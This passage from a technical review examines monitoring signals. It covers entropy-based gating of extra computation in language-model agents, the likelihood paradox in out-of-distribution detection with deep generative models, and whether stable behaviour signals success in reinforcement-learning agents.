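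The 0-or-1 label is a weaker measure than the definition of utility. In the four tasks with candidate actions, the agent's ordinary action is one of the five candidates, and the extra computation selects the one with the highest average score. The selected action therefore never scores below the ordinary one, so the data contain no record of harm. If chance makes a worse action look better, the label counts it as a benefit. With five equally good candidates and no ties, the ordinary action would score highest only one time in five, so the label would be 1 the other four times. A negative correlation in these tasks means that extra computation found an apparent improvement less often when entropy was high, not that it did harm.

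### What happened when the signs were reversed

Li and colleagues tested how much the direction matters by flipping the sign of every weight in the fitted gates for Qwen3-4B. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Never triggered | Always triggered | Learned gate | Reversed gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.0 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 58.2 |
| FEVER | 37.0 | 59.8 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 7.2 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.6 |
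| TWExpress | 67.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| APPS | 60.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Plancraft | 29.8 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 20.5 |

Reversal lowered performance by 37 points in HotpotQA and FEVER and by 23 in WebShop, but by less than 3 in each of the other tasks. This is good evidence that a gate's direction can matter a lot. It does not test entropy's direction specifically, because the reversal changed the sign of every weight at once, and the most informative feature in HotpotQA and FEVER was the step number.

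Li and colleagues conclude that a gate with the wrong direction is worse than no gate, and in an appendix they derive a formula in which the loss relative to the ungated agent grows with the strength of the signal. But the losses they cite in support are relative to the learned gate. Compared with the ungated agent, the reversed gate was 24 points worse in FEVER and 9 points worse in Plancraft, but 9 points better in HotpotQA, 13 points better in WebShop, and also better in TWExpress and APPS. In tasks where extra computation usually helps, even a gate with the wrong direction improves on no gate.

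FEVER is the one strong example of harm from a simple gate, since Plancraft's learned gate also did worse than no gate. FEVER's success rate with constant triggering is uncertain, because one table in the study gives it as 59.8 percent and another as 99.8. HotpotQA provides a further case of harm, from a small neural network that Li and colleagues also tried as the gate. It did about as well as the logistic gate with the right direction, at around 95 percent, but fell to 45.3 with the wrong one, below the ungated agent's 49.0. The logistic gate in that experiment stayed at 62.0 with the wrong direction.

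The proposed link between signal strength and damage is also less regular than it looks. For TWExpress, Li and colleagues measure signal strength by the entropy correlation of 0.290, but elsewhere they report a correlation of 0.477 for the step number in the same task. That is stronger than the best signal in WebShop, where reversal did eight times as much damage. They attribute the small loss in TWExpress to extra computation being safe at almost any step, which is plausible but means that signal strength alone doesn't predict the damage.

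### The comparison with fixed-direction gates

Li and colleagues compared their method with six existing rules. Five trigger on low confidence, high uncertainty or disagreement, and the sixth uses a fixed budget. Each pair in the table gives the learned gate's success rate, then that of the best fixed rule in that setting.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 95.2 / 95.0 | 92.3 / 91.2 | 95.5 / 95.0 |
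| WebShop | 43.8 / 35.7 | 57.3 / 43.0 | 41.7 / 37.8 |
| FEVER | 49.8 / 48.2 | 20.5 / 20.0 | 54.7 / 56.3 |
| TWExpress | 99.0 / 97.5 | 96.7 / 93.7 | 94.8 / 76.5 |
| APPS | 73.0 / 69.0 | 36.8 / 34.5 | 59.7 / 57.2 |
| Plancraft | 23.3 / 23.0 | 16.8 / 15.2 | 27.0 / 27.0 |

The learned gate had the highest success rate in 16 of the 18 settings, though its lead was under two points in eight of them. With Llama, it had a lower success rate than a confidence-based rule in FEVER and tied with two other rules in Plancraft, while using about a third as much compute as those two. One of the 16 settings was Qwen3 in Plancraft, where an agent with no gate succeeded 29.8 percent of the time, more often than with any of the methods.

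The case for learning is stronger than the narrow leads suggest, because the best fixed rule changed from setting to setting. A rule based on the model's stated uncertainty reached 95.0 percent in HotpotQA with Qwen3 but 31.2 percent with Phi-3.5. Each of the six fixed rules did much worse than the learned gate in at least one setting. The learned gate also used the least compute on average for Qwen3, 5.85 times as much as the ungated agent, compared with 6.33 to 8.26 times for the fixed rules. Those figures exclude the practice episodes.

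It is less clear that the gains come from learning the direction of uncertainty. In WebShop, high entropy went with more benefit in all three models, as the fixed rules assume, yet the learned gate beat them by 4 to 14 points. Its advantage there must come from something else, probably features such as the number of available actions. In HotpotQA, the results were the opposite of what a direction error would produce. All six fixed rules scored at least 94 percent with Llama, where the correlation was −0.346, while the five uncertainty-based rules scored between 31 and 88 percent with Phi-3.5, where it was positive. A rule that triggers at nearly every step barely depends on its direction, which may explain the good results. With Qwen3, two of the best fixed rules in HotpotQA used almost as much compute as constant triggering.

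### Does the two-source model explain the reversals?

The most direct way to test the explanation is to change the share of poor-context states and check whether the correlation moves as predicted. Li and colleagues did this in HotpotQA with Qwen3. In one condition they restricted the agent to a small set of passages, which should create more such states. In another they put the correct evidence in the prompt, which should leave fewer.

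| Condition | Success without extra computation | Entropy correlation | Step-number correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.0% | −0.041 | −0.494 |
| Restricted evidence | 44.0% | +0.119 | −0.608 |
| Correct evidence supplied | 82.0% | +0.311 | −0.147 |

Supplying the evidence raised the entropy correlation, as predicted. Restricting it also raised the correlation, by 0.16, which contradicts the prediction because, under the mixture formula, more poor-context states can only lower the slope. Li and colleagues report no sample sizes or intervals for these conditions, and success fell by only five points, so the manipulation may have been weak and the rise may be partly noise. They nonetheless describe the experiment as causal evidence for their model, pointing out that the step number was the dominant signal when evidence was scarce and entropy was dominant when evidence was plentiful.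 That is a different prediction, and the step number was already dominant in the unmodified task.

The unmodified condition has a problem of its own. Its entropy correlation is −0.041, while the main table gives −0.327 for the same task and model. The appendices never explain the gap. They repeat −0.327, computed from 1,208 steps, but they also report that entropy alone had an AUROC of about 0.50 for predicting benefit in HotpotQA. The two figures are hard to reconcile. For a yes-or-no outcome and a statistic with few ties, the Spearman correlation equals

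(2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of positive cases. The square root is at most 0.87, so a correlation of −0.327 requires an AUROC of 0.31 or lower, or at least 0.69 after flipping. An AUROC near 0.50 fits −0.041 much better. If the smaller value is right, entropy had almost no direction to reverse in HotpotQA. If the larger one is right, restricting the evidence moved the correlation even further the wrong way, by about 0.45.

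A second test compares early and late steps. Li and colleagues predict that the correlation should fall as an episode goes on, because the agent settles the easy choices first and the remaining uncertainty comes from missing information. It fell in four of the five tasks they could test with Qwen3, including from −0.176 to −0.437 in HotpotQA. But one could have used the same model to predict a rise, since an agent that searches for evidence should have better context later.

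The split into early and late steps also raises doubts about the main table.

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | All steps | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.327 | −0.176 | −0.437 |
| WebShop | +0.133 | +0.285 | −0.006 |
| FEVER | −0.119 | +0.054 | +0.078 |
| TWExpress | −0.290 | +0.161 | +0.008 |
| APPS | +0.317 | +0.102 | −0.144 |

In TWExpress, the correlation is clearly negative over all steps but clearly positive among early steps and near zero among late ones, so the negative value must come from differences between early and late steps. In FEVER, the correlation is slightly positive in both halves, though not distinguishable from zero in either. In APPS, the overall correlation is stronger than in either half, and the late steps have the opposite sign. For these three tasks, the sign an engineer would learn depends on whether the gate also takes the step number into account.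 Li and colleagues did a similar check by trajectory length and report that the negative sign in HotpotQA held in all three length groups. They give no such figures for FEVER, the task with the clearest reversal between models.

Their remaining test is whether measures of accumulated information are the most informative features where contexts are poor, and measures of choice where options are plentiful, as they expect. Step number was the most informative feature in HotpotQA, FEVER and TWExpress, which they class as poor-context tasks, but also in APPS, their main example of a task with many workable options. They interpret it as accumulated information in HotpotQA and FEVER and as debugging depth in APPS, so this result would have fitted their model in either kind of task.

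The two-source model is a reasonable explanation of how a sign could flip, but these experiments do not establish that the signs flipped for that reason. The case for learning the direction doesn't depend on the explanation, because an engineer who finds that the sign differs between Phi-3.5 and Llama on FEVER has to account for the difference whatever its cause.

### Other kinds of extra computation

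Other studies of when to spend computation support the usual direction in some settings and give weak evidence against it in another. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CATTS, one of the six fixed rules in the comparison. Its agent samples several candidate actions at each step and takes a vote. If the vote is badly split, another call to the model, the arbiter, chooses among the candidates. On web tasks with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, CATTS beat majority voting by up to 11.8 percent. The arbiter was most useful on contested steps and sometimes overruled a correct choice on steps with strong agreement, so high entropy was the right trigger. But in FEVER with Qwen3, the same rule reached only 32.2 percent, below the ungated agent's 37.0. The tasks and models differ, but so does the extra computation, since the agents in the comparison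 used simulated runs instead of an arbiter. Utility is defined for a particular kind of computation, so a direction learned for one kind may not hold for another.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) found the usual direction on questions much like those in HotpotQA. The study took three votes on each of 300 questions and compared the result with that of a debate between two copies of the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, when all three votes differed, debate corrected 16 wrong answers and made 2 right ones wrong. When the votes agreed or split two to one, it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. The pattern was the same but weaker in Ministral 3 8B. Llama-3.1-8B is also the model whose correlation in HotpotQA was −0.346. The studies used different kinds of entropy and computation. The questions in the debate study also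 came with a context to read, which makes them closer to the condition in which Qwen3 had the correct evidence and its correlation was positive.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, classifiers trained on entropy, vote margin and text length did no better than a simple rule that started a debate whenever all three votes differed. The rule itself gained 1.3 and 1.7 points over the best single procedure for the two models, too little to rule out chance. Entropy also missed many useful debates. With Llama, all three votes had agreed on 17 of the 47 answers that debate corrected.

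*Brief Is Better* (2026) found weak evidence of the opposite direction. It tested whether brief reasoning helps a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, choose and call the right software function. Entropy over the choice of function averaged 0.506 on the 60 tasks where reasoning helped and 0.634 on the 20 where it hurt. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.092), and using an entropy threshold to decide when to reason never beat always reasoning, which gave 64 percent accuracy. Deciding perfectly would have given 74 percent. Knowing the right direction would have helped little here, because the two groups' entropies overlapped too much.

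A designer can also learn whether an intervention helps or hurts overall without learning the direction of any statistic. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention, to estimate the three rates in their formula. For Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the intervention rescued about 12 percent of failures and ruined about 56 percent of successes. It would therefore raise the success rate only if more than 82 percent of tasks failed without it. About 89 percent did, so the pilot predicted a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version of the intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

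## The view that a monitor should measure distance from normal, tested on anomaly detection

Learning whether a high value of a statistic signals success or failure requires runs with known outcomes, including failures. On the third view, a monitor doesn't need to know this or have examples of failure, because it flags any run whose value is far above or below those of normal runs.

Measuring distance from normal works for episode length, whose meaning reversed between the pole task and the car task. If normal runs of the pole task all last 500 steps, a short run is far from normal. If normal runs of the car task last about 130 steps, give or take 15, a failure at 200 steps is also far from normal. The same rule handles both tasks, although it would also flag an exceptionally fast car run that succeeds in 85 steps.

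Anomaly detection is a good test of this view because researchers in that field usually have plenty of normal data and few examples of what they want to catch.

### The low-likelihood rule

Anomaly detection's older rule flags deviations in only one direction. A generative model learns the probability distribution of its training data and can then assign any new input a likelihood, which is the input's probability density under the model. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed treating inputs with low likelihood as novel. The rule seems safe because training raises the likelihood of normal data.

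Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this view on out-of-distribution images, here called foreign images. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles), then computed likelihoods for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

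New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the house numbers, which the model had not been trained on, took about 3,300 fewer bits. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, showed the same pattern. New clothing images averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and the handwritten digits of MNIST 1.833.

Swapping the two color datasets restored the expected order. In a model trained on SVHN, house numbers averaged 2.057 bits, and CIFAR-10 images had a lower likelihood. Low likelihood therefore correctly signaled abnormal images when house numbers were the normal data, but not when CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles were.

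The reversal occurs across several architectures and repeated training runs. Nalisnick and colleagues found it in two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow left it almost unchanged. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues later found it in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step (*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, 2024).

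Learning the direction for each task and model would not solve this problem. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, applied the low-likelihood rule to a single model trained on CIFAR-10. With images from other datasets counted as failures, the AUROC was 0.88 for celebrity faces and 0.16 for house numbers. A direction learned from the faces would have been wrong for the house numbers.

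### Why less varied images get higher likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. A standard normal distribution shows how this can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose normal data have d = 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood of a point x is

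log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. For outliers whose coordinates have standard deviation s, that sum averages ds². Their average log-likelihood therefore differs from that of normal data by

d(1 − s²)/2.

The average log-likelihood of outliers with a standard deviation of 0.9 is about 292 nats above that of normal data, and for outliers with a standard deviation of 1.1 it is about 323 nats below. The log-likelihood of normal data has a standard deviation of √(d/2), or about 39 nats, so both groups' averages are more than seven standard deviations from the normal average. The low-likelihood rule would have an AUROC of almost exactly 0 on the first group and almost exactly 1 on the second.

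The effect depends on high dimension because the gap grows with d, while the spread grows only with the square root of d. In one dimension, the outliers with standard deviation 0.9 score 0.095 nats higher on average, which is hard to notice when the scores of normal data vary by 0.71 nats.

The value of 0.9 is realistic, since the variances that Nalisnick and colleagues report imply that the standard deviation of SVHN's pixels is about 0.91 times that of CIFAR-10's pixels. But real pixels are not independent, and the measured gap of 3,300 bits is about 2,300 nats, so this simple model explains the sign of the effect but not its size.

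Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derived in 2022. If P is the normal data, Q the foreign data and M the model, then

E_P[log M] − E_Q[log M] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is entropy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model fits the data. Low likelihood works as a warning only if the left side is positive. In the example with standard deviation 0.9, the model's poor fit to the foreign data adds 32 nats, but the data's lower entropy subtracts 324, which gives the same 292 nats in the wrong direction.

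The formula predicts that raising the entropy of foreign images makes them easier to detect. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding random noise to SVHN images. The AUROC of the low-likelihood rule rose steadily and approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. This is good evidence for the explanation, because such faint noise doesn't change which house numbers the images show.

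### Flagging likelihoods on both sides

The density of the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about 55.4 units away, give or take 0.7. The region near the origin has so little volume that it holds almost no probability, despite its high density. Nearly all samples fall in the typical set, the region where log-likelihood is close to its average. The origin is outside this set because its log-likelihood is 1,536 nats above average.

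This suggests flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a test for a batch of M inputs. The alarm score is

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. Batches resampled from held-out normal data set the threshold. The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged with Glow as the model. It flagged at most 2 percent of normal batches.

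| Normal data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

The test detected images of house numbers when photographs were the norm, and vice versa, without any change of sign. But it needed batches of about ten images, all from the same anomalous source, and a monitor often has to judge one run at a time.

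Wang and colleagues scored single images with autoregressive models, which predict each pixel from the ones before it. The table compares AUROCs for the low-likelihood rule and a two-sided version that measures distance from the normal median. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and TinyImageNet contains varied photographs.

| Normal data | Foreign data | Low likelihood | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
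| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The two-sided rule corrected all four reversals, though in one case it did little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the neural network with a multivariate normal distribution. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the foreign data, flagging low likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.02, while the two-sided rule gave 0.76.

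On celebrity faces, where low likelihood was already the right warning sign, the two-sided rule lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a two-sided monitor uses up part of its allowed false alarms on the side where failures don't occur. Suppose failures shift a normally distributed statistic by two standard deviations in a known direction, and the engineer accepts false alarms on 5 percent of good runs. A one-sided monitor then catches 64 percent of the failures, while a two-sided monitor catches 52 percent.

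### Anomalies with ordinary likelihoods

A two-sided test on likelihood misses any anomaly whose likelihood is normal. Nalisnick and colleagues trained PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters. The two sets of likelihoods overlapped almost perfectly. The test flagged 1 percent of the NotMNIST batches and 3 to 5 percent of the Fashion-MNIST batches, and larger batches did not help. A test that used the model's gradients flagged every NotMNIST batch of ten, so the model contained information that separated the two datasets.

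A test based on distance from normal can also rank foreign data as more normal than the normal data. With single images and Glow, Dauncey and colleagues found that the two-sided test had an AUROC of 0.37 when CIFAR-10 was normal and celebrity faces were foreign, and 0.29 when ImageNet was normal. The test works only if foreign data lie farther from the normal average than normal data do, which is not the case when the foreign data are more uniform. If both groups have the same average log-likelihood and normally distributed scores, but the foreign group has half the spread, the AUROC is 0.30.

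The model also affects which anomalies go undetected. The two-sided AUROC for the same pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, was 0.77 with the autoregressive model that Wang and colleagues used.

One remedy is to measure distance on many statistics at once. Dauncey and colleagues computed how strongly each layer of the model would change if it were trained further on an image, and recorded each layer's normal range. They treated an image as suspicious if its numbers, taken together, were improbable. In batches of five, this raised the AUROC for faces against CIFAR-10 from 0.47 to 0.95. For single images, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.52, and with ImageNet as the normal data it stayed at 0.30. These results are encouraging for the third view when a monitor can pool several inputs from the same source, but much less so when it can't.

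### What no detector can guarantee

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that adding statistics cannot make a detector catch every kind of anomaly. For essentially any score that a detector computes from a single input, some foreign distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as normal data, so the detector can only guess which of the two an input came from.

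Their example starts with a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and moves every point onto the diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin, so (0.2, 1.4) goes to (1, 1). The new data all lie on one line, unlike the original cloud. But the density depends only on distance from the origin, so the likelihoods have the same distribution as before. The low-likelihood rule and the two-sided rule therefore both have an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that measured distance from the diagonal would separate these data easily, but it would miss other foreign data. A designer has to assume something about which anomalies matter.

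Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reach a related conclusion by re-expressing the data. When an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), no information is lost, but the density changes:

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so a point at x = 1 has twice the density of a point at x = 0.5. If the engineer records x⁴ instead, the density becomes 0.5 at the first point and 2 at the second. The ranking has reversed, although the points are the same and the model is perfect. If the engineer records x², every point has a density of 1, and neither the low-likelihood rule nor the two-sided rule separates any of them.

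Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-expressing the data in a suitable way can give the points almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They conclude that density is weak evidence of whether a point is anomalous unless the designer has a reason for the chosen representation.

The problem also arises with functions that aren't contrived. Dauncey and colleagues calculated how much the likelihood of 20 CIFAR-10 images changes when colors are described by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. The change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN that started the debate was 1.075 bits per dimension.

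The two impossibility papers disagree about why the image models failed. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models. They argue that nobody would draw a house number from the true distribution of CIFAR-10, so a perfect model would give it a density of zero, and no re-expression could raise that density.

They also show how small the error could be. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 100 foreign ones. If the model moves 0.01 percent of its probability to the foreign images, each of them becomes slightly more likely than any normal image. The model would still generate a normal image 9,999 times out of 10,000, and its average log-likelihood on normal data would fall by only 0.0001 nats.

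Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels gives every possible image some density, so the true density of an image of a house number need not be zero. Zhang and colleagues concede that their own assumption is untestable.

Zhang and colleagues also question the reasoning behind the typical set. In 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time, the typical sequences have about 75 heads. The sequence of 100 heads is more probable than any one of these, but it is not in the typical set. Replacing a typical sequence with it gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, so probability alone is no reason to exclude it. They accept that the two-sided test can work in practice, because a likelihood that is too high due to a model's error is also far from average.

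The designer of a monitor needs some idea of what the anomalies will be like, whether the fault lies in the models or in the statistic.

### Likelihood ratios and image complexity

Some corrections build in that idea by comparing two models. The score is

log p_model(x) − log p_background(x),

and a low value is the warning. Re-expressing the data changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the difference. The background model represents a guess about the anomalies. In one version, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019, it is a second generative model trained on corrupted copies of the normal data. In another, by Serrà and colleagues (2020), it is an ordinary image compressor such as PNG, which corrects for the tendency of simple images to get high likelihoods.

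The low-likelihood rule is the special case in which the background is uniform. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible detector if the anomalies are uniformly distributed. Images of house numbers are far from uniformly distributed over all possible images, most of which look like static.

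*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* compares these scores for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST. LSUN is a set of photographs of scenes.

| Foreign data | Low likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

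*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that both corrections repaired the reversal on MNIST but created a new failure elsewhere. The failure on noise occurs because noise has a very low likelihood under the model but a compressor can't shorten it. The correction therefore adjusts for the low likelihood as if complexity caused it, which cancels the evidence that noise is abnormal.

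Wang and colleagues found that the complexity correction worked very well when celebrity faces were the normal data, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.39 when TinyImageNet was the normal data and CIFAR-10 images were the outliers. In another of their experiments, the outliers were slightly more complex than the normal images, which contradicts the assumption behind the correction. They suggest that it may be best to develop detectors for each problem, using prior knowledge of the likely outliers. Such detectors would require knowledge of the setting, which the third view was meant to make unnecessary.

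### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Better generative models have not removed the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a Gaussian model that fitted its normal data well. Gradually replacing its learned covariance with a trivial one made the fit worse and detection steadily better. The study also found that a Diffusion Transformer, a more modern image model, can fail catastrophically as a detector.

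Researchers still use the low-likelihood rule as a baseline. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity, includes it alongside the typicality test and a method that compares three statistics at once with their normal values.

Newer methods mostly keep the idea of distance from normal and change what they measure. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a model that converts normal images into standard normal noise, and tests whether a new image also turns into such noise. This test examines more than the likelihood, but it is still subject to Le Lan and Dinh's result that an anomaly and a normal point can trade places without changing the overall distribution. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the earlier corrections for relying on one or a few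 numbers. It keeps the likelihoods from all the model's nodes and judges inputs in batches.

Kim and Yoon's method is the clearest example of replacing the direction with a comparison to normal data. A separate network, trained on a large collection of images, measures how similar a new image is to stored normal ones. The method then adds noise to the image, with more noise for less similar images, and flags it if its likelihood is low. This put the likelihoods in the expected order on all ten dataset pairs tested, including pairs where the order had been reversed under the plain rule.

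They then discarded the image and gave the generative model only the noise, and detection worked about as well. The generative model therefore contributed little knowledge of what normal images look like. That knowledge came from the similarity score, which set the amount of noise. The method does measure distance from normal, but it works because the separate network's features happen to capture the differences that matter between these datasets. An engineer who calibrates an alarm on successful agent runs also has to choose features, usually without a network that has already learned suitable ones.

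## Whether stable behavior means success in reinforcement learning and agents

Stability is a natural feature to monitor in agents because a competent agent should behave consistently, though a stuck agent also behaves consistently. In Gymnasium's pole task, an agent that always keeps the pole up until the step limit earns exactly 500 in every episode. Its scores have zero variance, as do those of an agent in the car task that never gets out of the valley and earns exactly −200 every time.

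Researchers use "stability" to mean at least four things: steady returns during training, agreement between runs, smooth motion within a run, and sticking to a routine. Any of them can occur with either success or failure.

### Steady returns during training

An agent's return is its total reward for an episode. Once the agent has learned a good policy, its returns should stop fluctuating. Ororbia and Mali (2022), in *Active Predicting Coding*, built a score on this idea, which they call relative stability:

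(1/K) Σ |(mᵢ − b) / b|.

K is the number of final episodes considered (100 in the experiments), mᵢ is a moving average of the return at episode i, and b is the best return among those episodes. A score of 0 means perfect steadiness.

Ororbia and Mali warn that an agent with a poor policy can also get a good score, as in their results for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They recommend reading the score alongside the average return.

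| Learning method | Average return | Relative stability (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|
| HER | 869 | 0.046 |
| LOGO | 4,163 | 0.085 |
| ActPC | 5,758 | 0.088 |
| TD3 | 37 | 0.607 |

The steadiest method earned about 15 percent of the best method's return. Across five simulated robots, the rank correlation between steadiness and return was +1 for Swimmer, +0.8 for Hopper, +0.4 for Walker, +0.2 for Half-Cheetah and −0.4 for Reacher. Each correlation is based on only four methods, so the negative one could easily be due to chance.

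The Reacher result also depends on how the score is calculated. TD3 had the worst average return there, −61.7, but the best stability score, 2.1. These figures imply that its best return was about −20, so its average was about 42 points below its best. LOGO's average was only about 7 points below its best, but its stability score was seven times worse because the formula divides by the best return, which was close to zero for LOGO.

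Returns can also look steady before they decline. Abdallah (2009), in *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence*, simulated 100 agents that learned where to send incoming tasks. With a learning algorithm called GIGA-WoLF, the average time to complete a task seemed to settle after about 75,000 steps and was still steady at 200,000, but the average entropy of the agents' choices was still falling. When Abdallah ran the simulation for longer, completion times began to get worse after 250,000 steps. With another algorithm, entropy and performance both stayed steady, so the useful warning sign in this simulation was the continuing change in entropy rather than its level.

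In other cases, flat returns come before an improvement. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, trained agents on the pole task with A2C, a standard algorithm. The agents' rewards changed little over the first 1,000 epochs but had risen sharply by epoch 1,600. Measures of how the agents moved began to change while the rewards were still flat. Returns alone would not have been enough to distinguish this plateau from the one in Abdallah's simulation.

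### Agreement between runs

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, distinguish among steadiness within a training run, agreement between training runs, and agreement between repeated runs of a finished policy. They measure agreement by the interquartile range of the returns, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

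The study compared five algorithms on simulated robots and trained each algorithm 30 times on each robot. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, had the best median performance during training but ranked relatively poorly on every measure of reliability after training. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had better median performance than IQN, but IQN was more reliable on many of the measures.

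Weak agents can look reliable partly because variability tends to grow with performance. A robot that can't walk earns almost no reward on any attempt, while one that can walk may get far on one attempt and fall early on another. Chan and colleagues therefore divide variability by a measure of performance. Suppose a strong agent has a median return of 1,000 and an interquartile range of 100, and a weak one has a median of 20 and a range of 10. The weak agent varies a tenth as much, but five times more relative to its median. This correction doesn't help with an agent that fails identically every time, because its range is zero before and after the division.

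These results compare algorithms, so they don't show whether agreement predicts success for any one policy. Still, agreement can't reveal an error that every attempt shares, as with the language models that kept writing the same wrong program.

### Smooth and steady motion

Frequent changes of direction were associated with failure in all three robot policies that Gupta tested. This suggests that smooth motion is a good sign, but it isn't enough to show success, because an agent that does nothing also never changes direction.

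In *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning*, Subaharan (2026) trained small policies that receive a noisy signal and output a probability of acting. One version used ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other added a training term that pulled the probability toward a slow-moving average of the signal. Subaharan counted how often the probability crossed 0.5 in an episode.

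| Task | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: the signal starts to rise at a random time | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Threshold Hover: the signal jitters around a threshold, then crosses it | 0 | 2.3 |
| Decision Window: only acting within a certain period earns a reward | 0 | 1.75 |

In Drift, the ordinary policy wavered more, but in the other two tasks it never wavered, because it never committed to acting. Subaharan therefore warns against interpreting stability measures in isolation.

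The study illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs. Subaharan recorded probabilities without carrying out the actions and reports no rewards, so we don't know which policy would have done better. Subaharan also says the extra term teaches the policy to accumulate evidence, but the policy has no memory and responds only to the current signal.

Redman compared steadiness across three control tasks by fitting a linear model to the agents' movements:

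z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t,

where z_t describes the recent states of the system, u_t is the agent's action, and A and B are matrices. The eigenvalues of A describe how parts of the motion grow or fade. If an eigenvalue has a norm (absolute size) of 1.02, that part of the motion grows about sevenfold in 100 steps. At 0.98 it shrinks to 13 percent, and at exactly 1 it neither grows nor fades. Redman uses the largest norm as the measure of stability and describes motion as more stable when this norm is closer to 1.

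Redman trained 25 agents with each of two algorithms, A2C and PPO, on each task. In the pole task and in Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently, the algorithm that earned higher rewards produced more stable motion. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part arm above a certain height, higher rewards went with less stable motion. Redman explains that launching the arm upward takes a short burst of movement, whereas balancing and landing require sustained control.

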